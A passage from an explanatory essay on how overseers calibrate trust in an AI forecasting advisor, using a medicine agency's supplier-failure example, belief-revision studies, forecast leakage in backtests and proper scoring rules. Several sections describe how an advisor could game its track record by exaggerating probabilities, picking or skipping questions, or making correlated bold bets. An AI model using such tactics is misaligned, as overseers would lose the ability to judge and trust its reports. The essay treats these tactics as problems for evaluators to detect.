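The overseer who updates one report at a time is less worried after the third warning than after the second. After two warnings, average trust in the advisor has fallen to 0.47, below the 0.5 of a coin toss, so the third counts as mild evidence that the supplier is fine. Repeated warnings from an advisor that had found real trouble would therefore dissuade the agency from acting.

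The middle column shows the correct calculation. Trust in the advisor also falls there, to 0.49 after three warnings, but the probability of failure keeps rising. Unlike the step-by-step method, this calculation preserves the connection between the two questions. After several warnings, two explanations remain plausible: the advisor is good and the supplier is in trouble, or the advisor is bad and the supplier is fine. It has become very unlikely that the advisor is good and the supplier is fine. An overseer who records only one number for the supplier and another for the advisor loses track of which combinations go together.

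The last two rows show an order effect. A warning and an all-clear from the same advisor should cancel out, and they do in the other columns. But the step-by-step overseer ends up at 16% or 13% depending on which came first, and no fact about the supplier justifies the difference.

The remedy is to keep the original reports and starting values, and redo the calculation from the beginning whenever a new report comes in. This is easy for a few reports about one supplier. Overseers also need to be careful about what counts as a new report, because an AI advisor that reviews the same documents twice has given only one warning.

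### Simulated overseers

Arithmetic on one supplier can't show whether belief-based updating makes people better informed. The step-by-step method is wrong in principle, but so are many rules of thumb that work well enough, and nobody recalculates everything from the start in ordinary life. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to test whether the method leaves people better informed.

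Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. One group of agents followed Olsson's rule, starting from an average trust of about two thirds. The other group assumed that the source was right 66% of the time and never revised that figure. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy and how often the hypothesis was true, ran each combination 1,000 times, and measured error as the squared gap between an agent's final belief and the truth.

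Agents that began with no opinion about the hypothesis gained almost nothing from revising their trust in the source. When sources were right more than half the time, these agents did slightly worse than agents whose trust stayed fixed. Both kinds of agent ended up misled when sources were usually wrong. Olsson's rule can represent a systematically wrong source, but the agents couldn't detect one because they could only check its reports against their own beliefs. Those beliefs had come from the source, so consistently false reports passed the check.

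Updating works better with good background knowledge. When the researchers gave agents the true base rate of the hypothesis to start from, those who updated did better than those who used a fixed guess. Their estimates of the source's accuracy also improved, though errors were still large over much of the range. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the page that accompanies the simulation code, similarly reports that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

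The medicine agency is nearer to the favourable case, since its 10% comes from records of comparable suppliers and is independent of the advisor. But a method can do better on average and still do badly in the cases that matter most. If the supplier really is about to fail, an agency that starts from an accurate 10% and lowers its trust in the advisor after each warning finishes at 19%, as in the table above, while one with fixed trust finishes at 47%. An accurate base rate for suppliers in general gives little information about the exceptional supplier that a bold prediction concerns.

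Von Sydow and colleagues then put 50 agents in a network. At each step, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world, and any agent whose belief passed 80% had a 25% chance of telling its neighbours. The hypothesis was always true. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that both talked and revised their trust learned fastest at first, but agents that talked and kept their trust fixed later overtook them. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust split into two camps that were sure of opposite answers. Once an agent considered a neighbour less reliable than a coin toss, anything the neighbour said in favour of the true hypothesis lowered the agent's belief in it.

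Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, measured how common such splits are. They simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents for 50 steps, a hundred times for each setting, with evidence that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. They called a group polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure the hypothesis was true and another was more than 99.9% sure it was false. This test is lenient because two such agents are enough to meet it, but a second measure, the widest gap between neighbouring beliefs, gave the same pattern.

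Among agents that worked alone, those with fixed trust never polarised, but those that revised their trust sometimes did, so belief-based updating can split a group without any conversation. Conversation had a much larger effect. Combining the two increased polarisation by more than the sum of their separate effects, and this excess grew with group size. Agents that revised their trust were about as accurate as those that did not.

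The simulated agents had no stake in the answer and no party loyalty. Hahn and colleagues conclude that polarisation does not require motivated reasoning, and that seems right. Two officials at the agency could read the same reports and honestly reach opposite views of the same advisor. If they then discuss their views and each trusts the other less for disagreeing, they will move further apart. Having each official write down a view of the advisor before the discussion would at least preserve a record of what they thought independently.

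### What people do with surprising claims

People revise their trust in this way without anyone asking them to. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments with short fictional scenarios. In one, a character called Michael names either valium or plenty to drink as one of the best remedies for a severe cough. For some participants Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and for others a drug addict. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 before and after hearing his claim.

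In two experiments, with 99 and 79 people, participants rated how convincing a claim was. A reliable source raised the ratings by about 1.8 and 2.2 points, while an unreliable source lowered them by 0.7 and 1.7 points. Participants therefore treated an unreliable source's word as a reason to believe the opposite. This fits Olsson's model but not Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a source can at worst leave belief unchanged.

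In two more experiments, 131 and 79 people rated the source. Expected claims raised a source's perceived reliability by about half a point both times. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the first experiment. In the second, the estimated drop was 0.2, but plausible values ranged from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so the result is inconclusive. The unexpected claims may not have been surprising enough. Before hearing who made them, a separate group from the same online population had rated them 4.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.0 in the original experiment.

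The last experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read one claim by a source and then rated a second, unrelated one, such as Michael's statement that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the second claim more convincing by 0.64 points when the first had been expected than when it had been unexpected. A further group saw only the second claim, and their ratings were close to those of people who had first read an expected claim. This suggests that the gap arose mostly because an unexpected first claim made the second less convincing, and that an expected one added little. However, the difference between reading an unexpected first claim and reading no first claim fell just short of the researchers' threshold for a clear effect.

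The sources in these experiments were imaginary people described in a phrase, and nobody gave a probability, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to an AI advisor. The spillover is still a concern for the agency, because an overseer startled by the advisor's 60% may discount its next forecast, about a different supplier, without noticing why. Collins and colleagues point out that a listener can react this way to any claim that sounds unlikely, and that such claims are far more common than claims known to be false.

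### When the reference forecast is the weak part

Every calculation so far assumed that the 10% estimate was right. If the analysts had overlooked a wave of failures among antibiotic makers and the right figure was 30%, the same warning would have raised the probability of failure to 60% and lowered trust only from 0.70 to 0.61. Using 10% would then have lowered trust in the advisor too much because of the analysts' mistake.

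When Scott Alexander dismissed the AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty to slow down AI, the doubtful number was his own estimate. In the softened model, with *a* at 0.5, an overseer who had given the treaty a 10% chance would raise trust in the advisor from 0.70 to 0.79 after a forecast of "no treaty", while one who had given it an 80% chance would lower trust from 0.70 to 0.55. This difference comes entirely from the overseers' prior opinions about the treaty, which carry no information about the advisor.

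Alexander gave a better argument than surprise when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. That argument is based on outcomes, so it would be good even for somebody who found 1% entirely plausible.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had been furthest off, always expecting too little progress. AI researchers did better but also expected too little. Todd, who writes about AI and had been more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual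 revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Problem in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

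An overseer who used Todd's 7% as the reference forecast and started with 0.70 trust in an advisor would have cut that trust to 0.42 on hearing the advisor make Schmidt's prediction. The fault would have been in the reference forecast, not the formula. Nearly everyone the overseer could have consulted had a faulty forecast too, so checking with a few more informed people would not have helped.

How much credit the successful forecast deserves again depends on *a*. Some people predict an imminent breakthrough every year, and they all look prescient when AI advances faster than expected. Some very bold forecasts also turned out to be wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress fast enough to produce superintelligence within about three years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in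 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. They had predicted progress that was too fast, but their error was smaller than that of most forecasters, who had predicted progress that was too slow.

Todd's findings give Alexander only limited support, because they concern what AI systems can do and how much money they earn. Most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and they were right about these wider effects. A treaty between two governments is a political event, and superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting such events. Faster AI progress could make a treaty more likely, so forecasters who underestimated that progress may also have underestimated the chance of a treaty somewhat, but their errors about AI progress in mathematics are a weak reason to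 set aside their treaty forecast.

The systems' forecast is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster with no special knowledge would also give a very low probability to almost any unprecedented treaty. This makes *a* for "this will not happen" close to 0.9. The AI systems should therefore gain almost no trust if no treaty is signed, and lose a great deal if one is.

Before lowering trust in an advisor for contradicting a reference forecast, an overseer should check how accurate similar reference forecasts have been. The agency can do this from its own files. If it has given 200 suppliers about a 10% chance of failing, roughly 20 should have failed. If 45 did, the agency's forecasts were too low, and the advisor's 60% is less surprising than it seemed.

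### Keeping the loss provisional

The overseer's opinion of the claim strongly affects its trust in the advisor, but only until the outcome is known. In the count of 1,000 situations, a higher base rate would have increased the 63 and the 15 in the "supplier fails" column by the same proportion, so the share of reliable advisors in that column would have stayed at 0.81. The 0.32 in the other column would also have stayed the same. Once the agency knows what happened to the supplier, it can calculate its trust in the advisor without the analysts' 10%. It still needs its starting trust of 0.70, an estimate of how accurate reliable advisors are, and a value for *a*.

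So when a surprising claim lowers an overseer's trust in the advisor, the overseer should treat the drop as provisional until the outcome is known. The overseer should keep the original figure of 0.70 on file and write 0.46 beside it as an interim figure, with the date and the reason. Once the outcome is known, the overseer should discard the interim figure and update from 0.70.

An overseer who instead updates from 0.46 counts the same surprise twice. Trust then comes out at 0.60 rather than 0.81 if the supplier fails, and at 0.14 rather than 0.32 if it survives. Either way, the overseer penalizes the advisor for having disagreed with the analysts, and over a series of bold predictions could lose trust in an advisor that was often right.

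The same mistake, which feels like ordinary caution, can also lead to the wrong decision about the supplier. The 28% already allows for the possibility that the advisor is unreliable. An overseer who first lowers trust to 0.46 because the claim is surprising, and then uses that lower figure to reassess the warning, will get 19%. This is just below the €4 million contract's break-even point of 20%, so the agency would turn down a contract it should buy.

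The interim figure of 0.46 is the right trust to apply if the advisor makes a forecast about a different supplier next week, provided the overseer is confident in the 10% and in the estimate of *a*. It is a poor basis for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as dropping the advisor, because an advisor that is no longer consulted has little chance to build the record that would correct the mistake.

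The agency can get some evidence about the advisor without waiting six months. If the advisor cites a regulator's notice as the basis for its 60% estimate, the agency can look for the notice. If the notice does not exist, the advisor has got a checkable fact wrong, and the agency can lower its trust today and keep it lowered even if the supplier later fails.

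## Recording predictions so that they can be scored

An overseer can compare a forecast with its outcome only if somebody wrote the forecast down and made it specific enough to be judged right or wrong. The advisor's 60% forecast nearly meets that standard, but a more typical warning would be "serious supply trouble is coming." The advisor could claim that this warning was right if the supplier went under, shipped two late orders or lost a licence, and if nothing happened, it could say that the trouble was still coming.

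### From a warning to questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use the term proto-question for a question about the future whose gist is clear but whose wording is too loose for anyone to settle objectively. Suppose the agency presses the advisor on 2 January and turns its warning into three questions, with these invented figures:

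| Question | What settles it | Reference forecast | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company have entered insolvency proceedings by 30 June? | National insolvency register | 10% | 60% |
| Will it deliver less than 80% of the antibiotic packs ordered for January to March? | The agency's delivery log | 15% | 45% |
| Will the antibiotic be on the regulator's shortage list on 30 June? | The published list | 8% | 20% |

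One of these events can happen without the others. For example, a company may keep shipping under an administrator after it becomes insolvent, or run out of an ingredient while it is still solvent. On the analysts' figures, the chance that at least one of the three happens is between 15% and 33%, depending on how much they overlap. A warning vague enough to cover all three would therefore come true fairly often even if the advisor knew nothing.

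Each entry in the record needs the exact claim, its probability, the deadline and the source that will settle it. It also needs the time of the forecast, so that nobody credits the advisor with predicting news it had already read, and the model version, because a new version counts as a new advisor. The entry should include the advisor's instructions and whether it could search the web, since both affect its answers. Finally, it needs the reference forecast, which the analysts have to record before they hear the advisor's, because an analyst who would have said 10% may say 25% after hearing 60%.

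Writing questions that can be settled takes work. Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents draft questions, tighten the wording and discard weak ones, and it kept 1,499 of 14,073. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions it kept and found three that nobody could settle. In two cases the named source did not publish the figures needed, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data. Metaculus, where people write the questions, annuls about 8%. The agency should check that its source publishes the number, and write down what will happen to the question if publication stops.

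Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so a hundred questions would take the agency about 22 hours. AI agents can do it faster, but they got 4 of the 100 wrong. An agency that uses them should at least not let the advisor score its own predictions.

### What a hit count leaves out

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade in the following edition. Of the 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The authors never edit a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict.

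But the published record gives no probabilities. If the authors had put 50% on every prediction, 33 hits would be about what they should have expected. At 90% each, they should have expected 62, and the record would show severe overconfidence.

It has no reference forecasts either. It rightly says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern events with low base rates. Getting 33 right would be extraordinary if informed people would have given each prediction a 10% chance, since about seven should then have come true, but unremarkable if they would have said 50%. Reconstructing those opinions now is hard because events that happened tend to look likelier in hindsight.

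Scorers can be generous with partial hits. The predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is a success rate of 20% if partial hits count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit. Questions with fixed thresholds would have resolved each partial hit as yes or no.

### Choosing the reference forecast

The agency could compare the advisor's predictions with a base rate, its analysts' judgement, a crowd forecast or a market price. The stronger this reference is, the harder it is for the advisor to earn credit by beating it. The overseer has to choose the reference before the outcomes are known, because choosing it afterwards could make the same advisor look good or bad.

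The date of the reference matters too. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due, but grades them against the price on the due date. Dominus calculated that a program copying the older price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, and one copying the newer price 72.26. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 fail to beat the first figure and 239 fail to beat the second. So 35 entries seem to add something when compared with the older price, but not when compared with the newer one.

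The agency's analysts should update their estimate on the day they ask the advisor the question. If they settle on 10% in January, a ratings firm downgrades the supplier in February, and the advisor answers in March, the advisor gets credit for public news that the analysts' estimate doesn't reflect.

The record should also state whether the advisor saw the reference forecast. By Dominus's count, ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 when they see the market price and 51.5 when they don't, while answering 50% to every question scores 50. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much a system improves on the human crowd's forecast, so that copying the crowd earns no credit and there is no need to hide its forecast. Hiding it still helps the agency, because if the advisor also arrives at 10%, the agency knows that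 it got there independently.

### Who chooses the questions

The State of AI Report chooses which predictions to make, as pundits generally do. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual scoring rules use only the forecasts and ignore which questions a person chose to answer. An advisor with no special skill can exploit this in several ways. In the invented examples below, "right" means on the correct side of 50%.

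| What the advisor does | What it can cite | What the full record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own questions | 40 right out of 40 | Every question asked whether a large, healthy supplier would survive the month, and the analysts had said 99% each time |
| Skips the hard questions | 76 right out of 80, or 95% | A second advisor did equally well on those 80, also tried the 20 hard ones, got 12 right and shows 88% |
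| Makes many bold predictions and cites the hits | Five failures, each predicted at 60% | It put 60% on 50 suppliers. Five failed, as the 10% base rate would suggest, when its forecasts implied 30 |

The overseer should therefore choose the list of questions, preferably by a rule that leaves little discretion, such as asking once a quarter about every supplier of a medicine with fewer than three makers. The questions should also resemble the decisions the agency faces. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, the answer to "will it happen within three months?" is almost always no. A list full of such questions would overstate the skill of any advisor that had learned to say no.

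Publishing the list far in advance gives AI developers time to train for it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that developers now know where ForecastBench's data questions come from and can train for them.

A strict list of questions would exclude some of the most useful warnings, those about dangers nobody had thought to ask about. The agency can let the advisor propose questions, as long as the agency records each one immediately with a reference forecast and tallies them separately.

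### Skipped questions and late forecasts

Even with a fixed list, an advisor may decline to answer some questions. ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of questions and enters 50% for any that are missing. That default suits questions whose probability is close to 50%, but for a supplier with a 10% base rate, it would record a bold prediction that the advisor never made. The reference forecast is a better default here because the advisor then neither gains nor loses against the reference by not answering.

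Similarly, Metaculus tournaments rank people by the sum of their peer scores, according to the site's *Scores FAQ*. A peer score measures how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same question. Skipped questions count as zero, and so does the time before a forecaster's first prediction, because Metaculus averages scores over the whole period a question is open. Someone who makes a nearly certain forecast only on the last day of a five-day question gets a fifth of the score that forecast would have received over all five days. Many tournament questions also begin with a period when the crowd's forecast is hidden, so that nobody can copy it.

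Scoring an advisor by its average rather than its sum rewards it for skipping questions where its advantage is small. Suppose an advisor can beat the others by 10 points on each of ten questions it knows well and by 1 point on each of ninety more. If it answers all hundred questions instead of only the ten, its average falls from 10 to 1.9, while its sum rises from 100 to 190.

For its yearly accuracy medals, however, Metaculus does use an average, dividing a forecaster's total score by their coverage. Coverage is the fraction of each question's open period during which the forecaster had an active forecast, summed over all questions. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* says that coverage below 30 counts as 30, so that nobody wins by getting lucky on one question. The selective advisor above would score 100 divided by 30, or 3.3, which is still more than it would score by answering every question. Averaging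 may suit a contest meant to be open to people with little time, but an agency that needs an answer about every supplier should use the sum.

Neither method accounts for predictions that depend on the same event. Suppose five antibiotic makers buy an ingredient from one factory, and the advisor estimates a 50% chance that the factory will close and ruin them all. Its honest forecast of ruin is 50% for each company. If it forecasts 95% for each instead, there is a 50% chance that it will seem to have made five excellent predictions. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example in which a system that treats one candidate's election victory as certain, and bases all its other forecasts on it, has a better chance of topping a leaderboard than a careful system.

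Metaculus gives less weight to questions it finds highly correlated. The agency can give each of the five claims a weight of one fifth, and should similarly reduce the weight of the three questions about its own supplier. It should assign the weights before the outcomes are known. Testing the advisor over several separate periods also helps, because an advisor that is only guessing is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

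### Events that can happen at any time

The prediction "Serious supply trouble is coming" has no deadline, so events can prove it right but never wrong. Adding a deadline solves only part of the problem. If the advisor predicts that a supplier will fail before 30 June, the agency can record a correct prediction as soon as the supplier fails, but it must wait until 30 June to record an incorrect one.

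An overseer who reviews the record before all the questions are due can see a distorted sample. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve No after five years. Someone who says 99% to all ten will look nearly perfect next week, because only the five or so that came true will have resolved. The remedy is to wait until every question asked in the same batch is due, then score them together.

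Averaging scores over time creates a related loophole. If the average covered only the days before the event, a forecaster could say nearly 100% at the start, because a question that resolves early can only resolve Yes, and lower the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the remaining days as zero. If the supplier fails after one month of six, the average includes one month of scores and five months of zeros.

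Scoring is also difficult because most people prefer rewards sooner, as Hoga and Lehmann (2026) point out in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. Suppose a forecaster thinks the supplier has a 40% chance of failing within six months, with 30 points in the first three months and 10 in the next three. If the forecaster values credit in the first three months twice as much as later credit, the early failures count double. The forecast with the greatest expected reward is then (40 + 30) / (100 + 30), or 54%, even under a scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty. Hoga and Lehmann prove that the same preference also makes forecasts of when an event will happen too early.

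To test whether people behave this way, the study compared each of 202 active Metaculus forecasters' predictions on two kinds of resolved question, adjusting for topic. There were 775 questions about events with a fixed date, such as an election, and 798 about events that could happen early but could be ruled out only at the end of the question period. Forecasts for fixed-date events were close to the true frequencies. On the other kind of question, the average forecast was about 79% for events that happened 70% of the time.

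This was not an experiment, and a tendency to expect dramatic events too soon could produce the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann reply that, as their theory predicts, the forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions about whether something would *not* happen. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because someone who overestimates the chance that an event will happen will also underestimate the chance that it won't.

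A developer that keeps the versions of an AI advisor that gain early praise could give the advisor the same bias that impatience gives people, even if the advisor is not impatient itself.

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. Raising later rewards to offset impatience requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing how far off each one is. Removing rewards also removes a reason to try hard, and reputation would still act as a reward. They prefer the fourth remedy, which is to ask about fixed dates and withhold each grade until its date. The agency would ask whether the supplier will have entered insolvency proceedings by 31 March, by 30 June and by 31 December, and would wait until each date to grade that answer, even if the supplier collapses in February. No grading rule can stop everyone in the office from learning in February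 that the advisor was right, though.

### Testing an advisor on the past

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often run backtests, in which a system "predicts" past events using only information from before they happened. The danger is leakage, where the answer reaches the system anyway.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a test in 2025 includes only settled questions, a system with that information can infer that the answer is no. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10% in another. A backtest should include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

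Question sets built in hindsight also miss some cases. A company that closes gets little news coverage afterwards, so a program that generates questions from news articles will seldom produce any about it. The medicine agency would make the same mistake if it tested its advisor on today's list of suppliers, which no longer includes those that failed. It needs the list from the start of the test period.

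Web search can also leak answers to a model being tested on past questions. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. One article from 2016 leaked later information only through a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. They then gave a language model 93 questions with leaked answers and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly but 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, so nearly all its apparent skill came from the leaks.

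Developers have added defences against leakage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters search results by date, uses an AI to check each result, sets date limits on its other tools and blocks the sites that settle the questions. Some leakage probably survives even careful filtering. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 1.37% of 10,000 filtered search results. If these leaks were spread at random, an advisor that read fifty search results per question would see at least one leak on about half of its questions, although many of the leaks would be irrelevant to the answer.

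The model's training data may also contain the outcome, a problem called leakage. The common check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied a check of this kind to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still failed. Even without leakage, a model's forecasts get worse for months further past its cutoff because its information is older. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this decline from leakage.

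Leakage matters especially for bold predictions because it improves scores most when the outcome was a surprise. Suppose a model without leakage would have given a supplier a 10% chance of failing, and the supplier failed. If traces of the news in the model's training data pull the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, its squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.81 to 0.20. In a backtest, this is indistinguishable from a bold prediction that came true.

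Zhang and Stadie tested the idea by training two copies of a model on the same material, except that only one copy's documents stated the real outcomes. At the highest dose, the false gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth, but the gain on the hardest fifth was still smaller than their formula predicted.

Measuring leakage requires an outside comparison. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since performance without leakage should decline gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie used such methods and found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five other models, though their tests could have missed modest amounts.

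Backtests remain useful for deciding which advisors are worth trying. FutureSearch (2026), whose bot was then leading Metaculus's summer tournament for forecasting bots, did most of its development on questions whose answers were already known, but it treats live tournaments as the authoritative test. The medicine agency can likewise keep backtest results in a separate file and base its trust only on forecasts it logged before anyone knew the answer.

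## Scoring the record without rewarding exaggeration

The agency needs a formula that grades the advisor by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, but one obvious choice rewards exaggeration. Suppose the agency records a supplier's failure as 1 and its survival as 0, and sets the penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. An advisor that believes a supplier has a 60% chance of failing expects a penalty of 0.48 if it reports 60%. If it reports 100% instead, the penalty is 1 when the supplier survives and 0 when it fails, so the expected penalty is only 0.40. Under this formula, the advisor does best by reporting 100% whenever it believes failure is more likely than not.

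Squaring the distance fixes this. The average squared distance is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The advisor's 60% forecast gets a penalty of 0.16 if the supplier fails and 0.36 if it survives, while the analysts' 10% forecast gets 0.81 if it fails and 0.01 if it survives.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Say the advisor believes that the probability of failure is *p* and reports *r*. The penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the supplier fails and *r*² if it survives, so the advisor expects

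*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Both sides expand to *p* − 2*pr* + *r*². The advisor can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the event's uncertainty. It controls only (*r* − *p*)², which is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. A scoring rule is proper if no other report does better than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, as is the case here.

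The Brier score can also be expressed in money. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that any decision under uncertainty generates a proper scoring rule, because someone who acts on a forecast loses least, on average, when the forecast is the true probability. The rule is the Brier score if the agency is offered standby contracts at prices spread evenly from zero to €20 million, the full cost of a shortage, and buys whenever the forecast makes the contract worthwhile. Compared with an agency that knew the outcomes, it then loses an average of €10 million times the Brier score, so lowering the score by 0.01 saves €100,000 per supplier.

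### What a bold forecast earns against the reference

If the reference forecast is *q*, the same algebra gives it an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Subtracting the advisor's penalty from the reference's removes the part that nobody controls:

expected gain over the reference = (*q* − *p*)² − (*r* − *p*)²

This is the relative score, with the sign arranged so that a positive number means the advisor did better.

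Suppose the reference is 10% and the advisor's evidence supports 40%. An honest report has an expected score of 0.3², or 0.09. Reporting 70% has an expected score of zero, because 70% is as far above 40% as the reference is below it. Reporting 80% has an expected score of −0.07. The advisor does best by reporting the probability its evidence supports, and the more it knows that the analysts don't, the more it can expect to gain from an honest report.

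For the supplier in the running case, the halfway point between 10% and 60% is 35%. If the advisor's evidence supports a probability above 35%, its report of 60% has a positive expected gain. If the evidence supports only 20%, the report loses 0.15 on average, though it still gains 0.65 if the supplier fails.

The formula leaves some room for exaggeration. An advisor that believes 40% and says 50% loses only 0.01 and still beats the reference comfortably. A positive relative score therefore shows that an advisor adds something, but not that its probabilities are honest. Even this small penalty deters exaggeration only if the advisor's reward is the score itself. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that honesty is the best policy for forecasters who are paid their scores, but not when only the top scorer wins a prize.

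### When a confident forecast is wrong

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper. If an advisor believes *p* and reports *r*, its expected penalty is −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). The slope of this penalty with respect to *r* is (*r* − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)], so the penalty falls until *r* reaches *p* and rises afterwards. Metaculus uses the same logarithm to compare bots with professional forecasters.

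The table shows the expected gain over a 10% reference forecast for an advisor that believes the probability is 40%. The two scores have different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Advisor reports | Expected Brier gain | Expected log gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 99% | −0.26 | −1.78 |
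| 100% | −0.27 | Infinite loss |

The advisor can forecast up to about 77% under the log score before it falls behind the reference, compared with 70% under the Brier score, so the log score is not always stricter. The two scores differ most near certainty. No single Brier penalty can exceed 1, but the log penalty for a confident miss has no upper limit, and one wrong forecast of 100% incurs an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset.

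The log score's severity is useful when small probabilities matter. Suppose one advisor gives a contaminated batch a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and the contamination happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. An agency that insures against rare disasters needs to know which advisor's estimate was ten times lower.

An overseer can also use log scores as evidence about the advisor. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so the overseer can convert it into odds. In simulations, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) found that comparing log scores came close to the greatest possible power to detect the better forecast. The paper's explanation for this result applies when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, which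 is rare in practice.

But a rule that heavily penalizes one bad miss also heavily penalizes one clerical error. When Bosse and colleagues had AI agents settle questions, the agents got 4 in 100 wrong. If such an error marks a correct 99.9% forecast as wrong, the log penalty is 6.9, about the same as the total for ten forecasts of 50%. Some statistical guarantees also require a bounded score. The main theorems in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) cover only bounded scores such as Brier's, though the paper offers other methods for unbounded ones.

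For supplier failures, where most forecasts lie between 5% and 70%, the Brier score is the safer choice. An overseer who cares about very rare events should use the log score and announce beforehand that any forecast above 99.9% will count as 99.9%, and any below 0.1% as 0.1%.

### Ten deliveries scored by hand

Suppose the agency asks which of ten suppliers will miss their delivery dates next month. Past deliveries suggest a 30% chance for each, so that is the reference. The advisor predicts an 80% chance for five of them and 10% for the other five. Four suppliers deliver late.

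| Advisor said | Outcome | Number of suppliers | Advisor's penalty, each | Reference's penalty, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Late | 3 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 80% | On time | 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 10% | Late | 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 10% | On time | 4 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The advisor's penalties add up to 2.25, an average of 0.225. The reference's add up to 2.50, an average of 0.25, so the advisor is ahead by 0.025 per question. On the log score it is ahead by 0.34 in total, so these ten outcomes were about 1.4 times as probable under its forecasts as under the reference's, which is very little evidence in the advisor's favor.

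If the advisor had said 0% instead of 10%, its Brier total would have been 2.40, still better than the reference, but its log score would have been infinitely bad because of the one late delivery.

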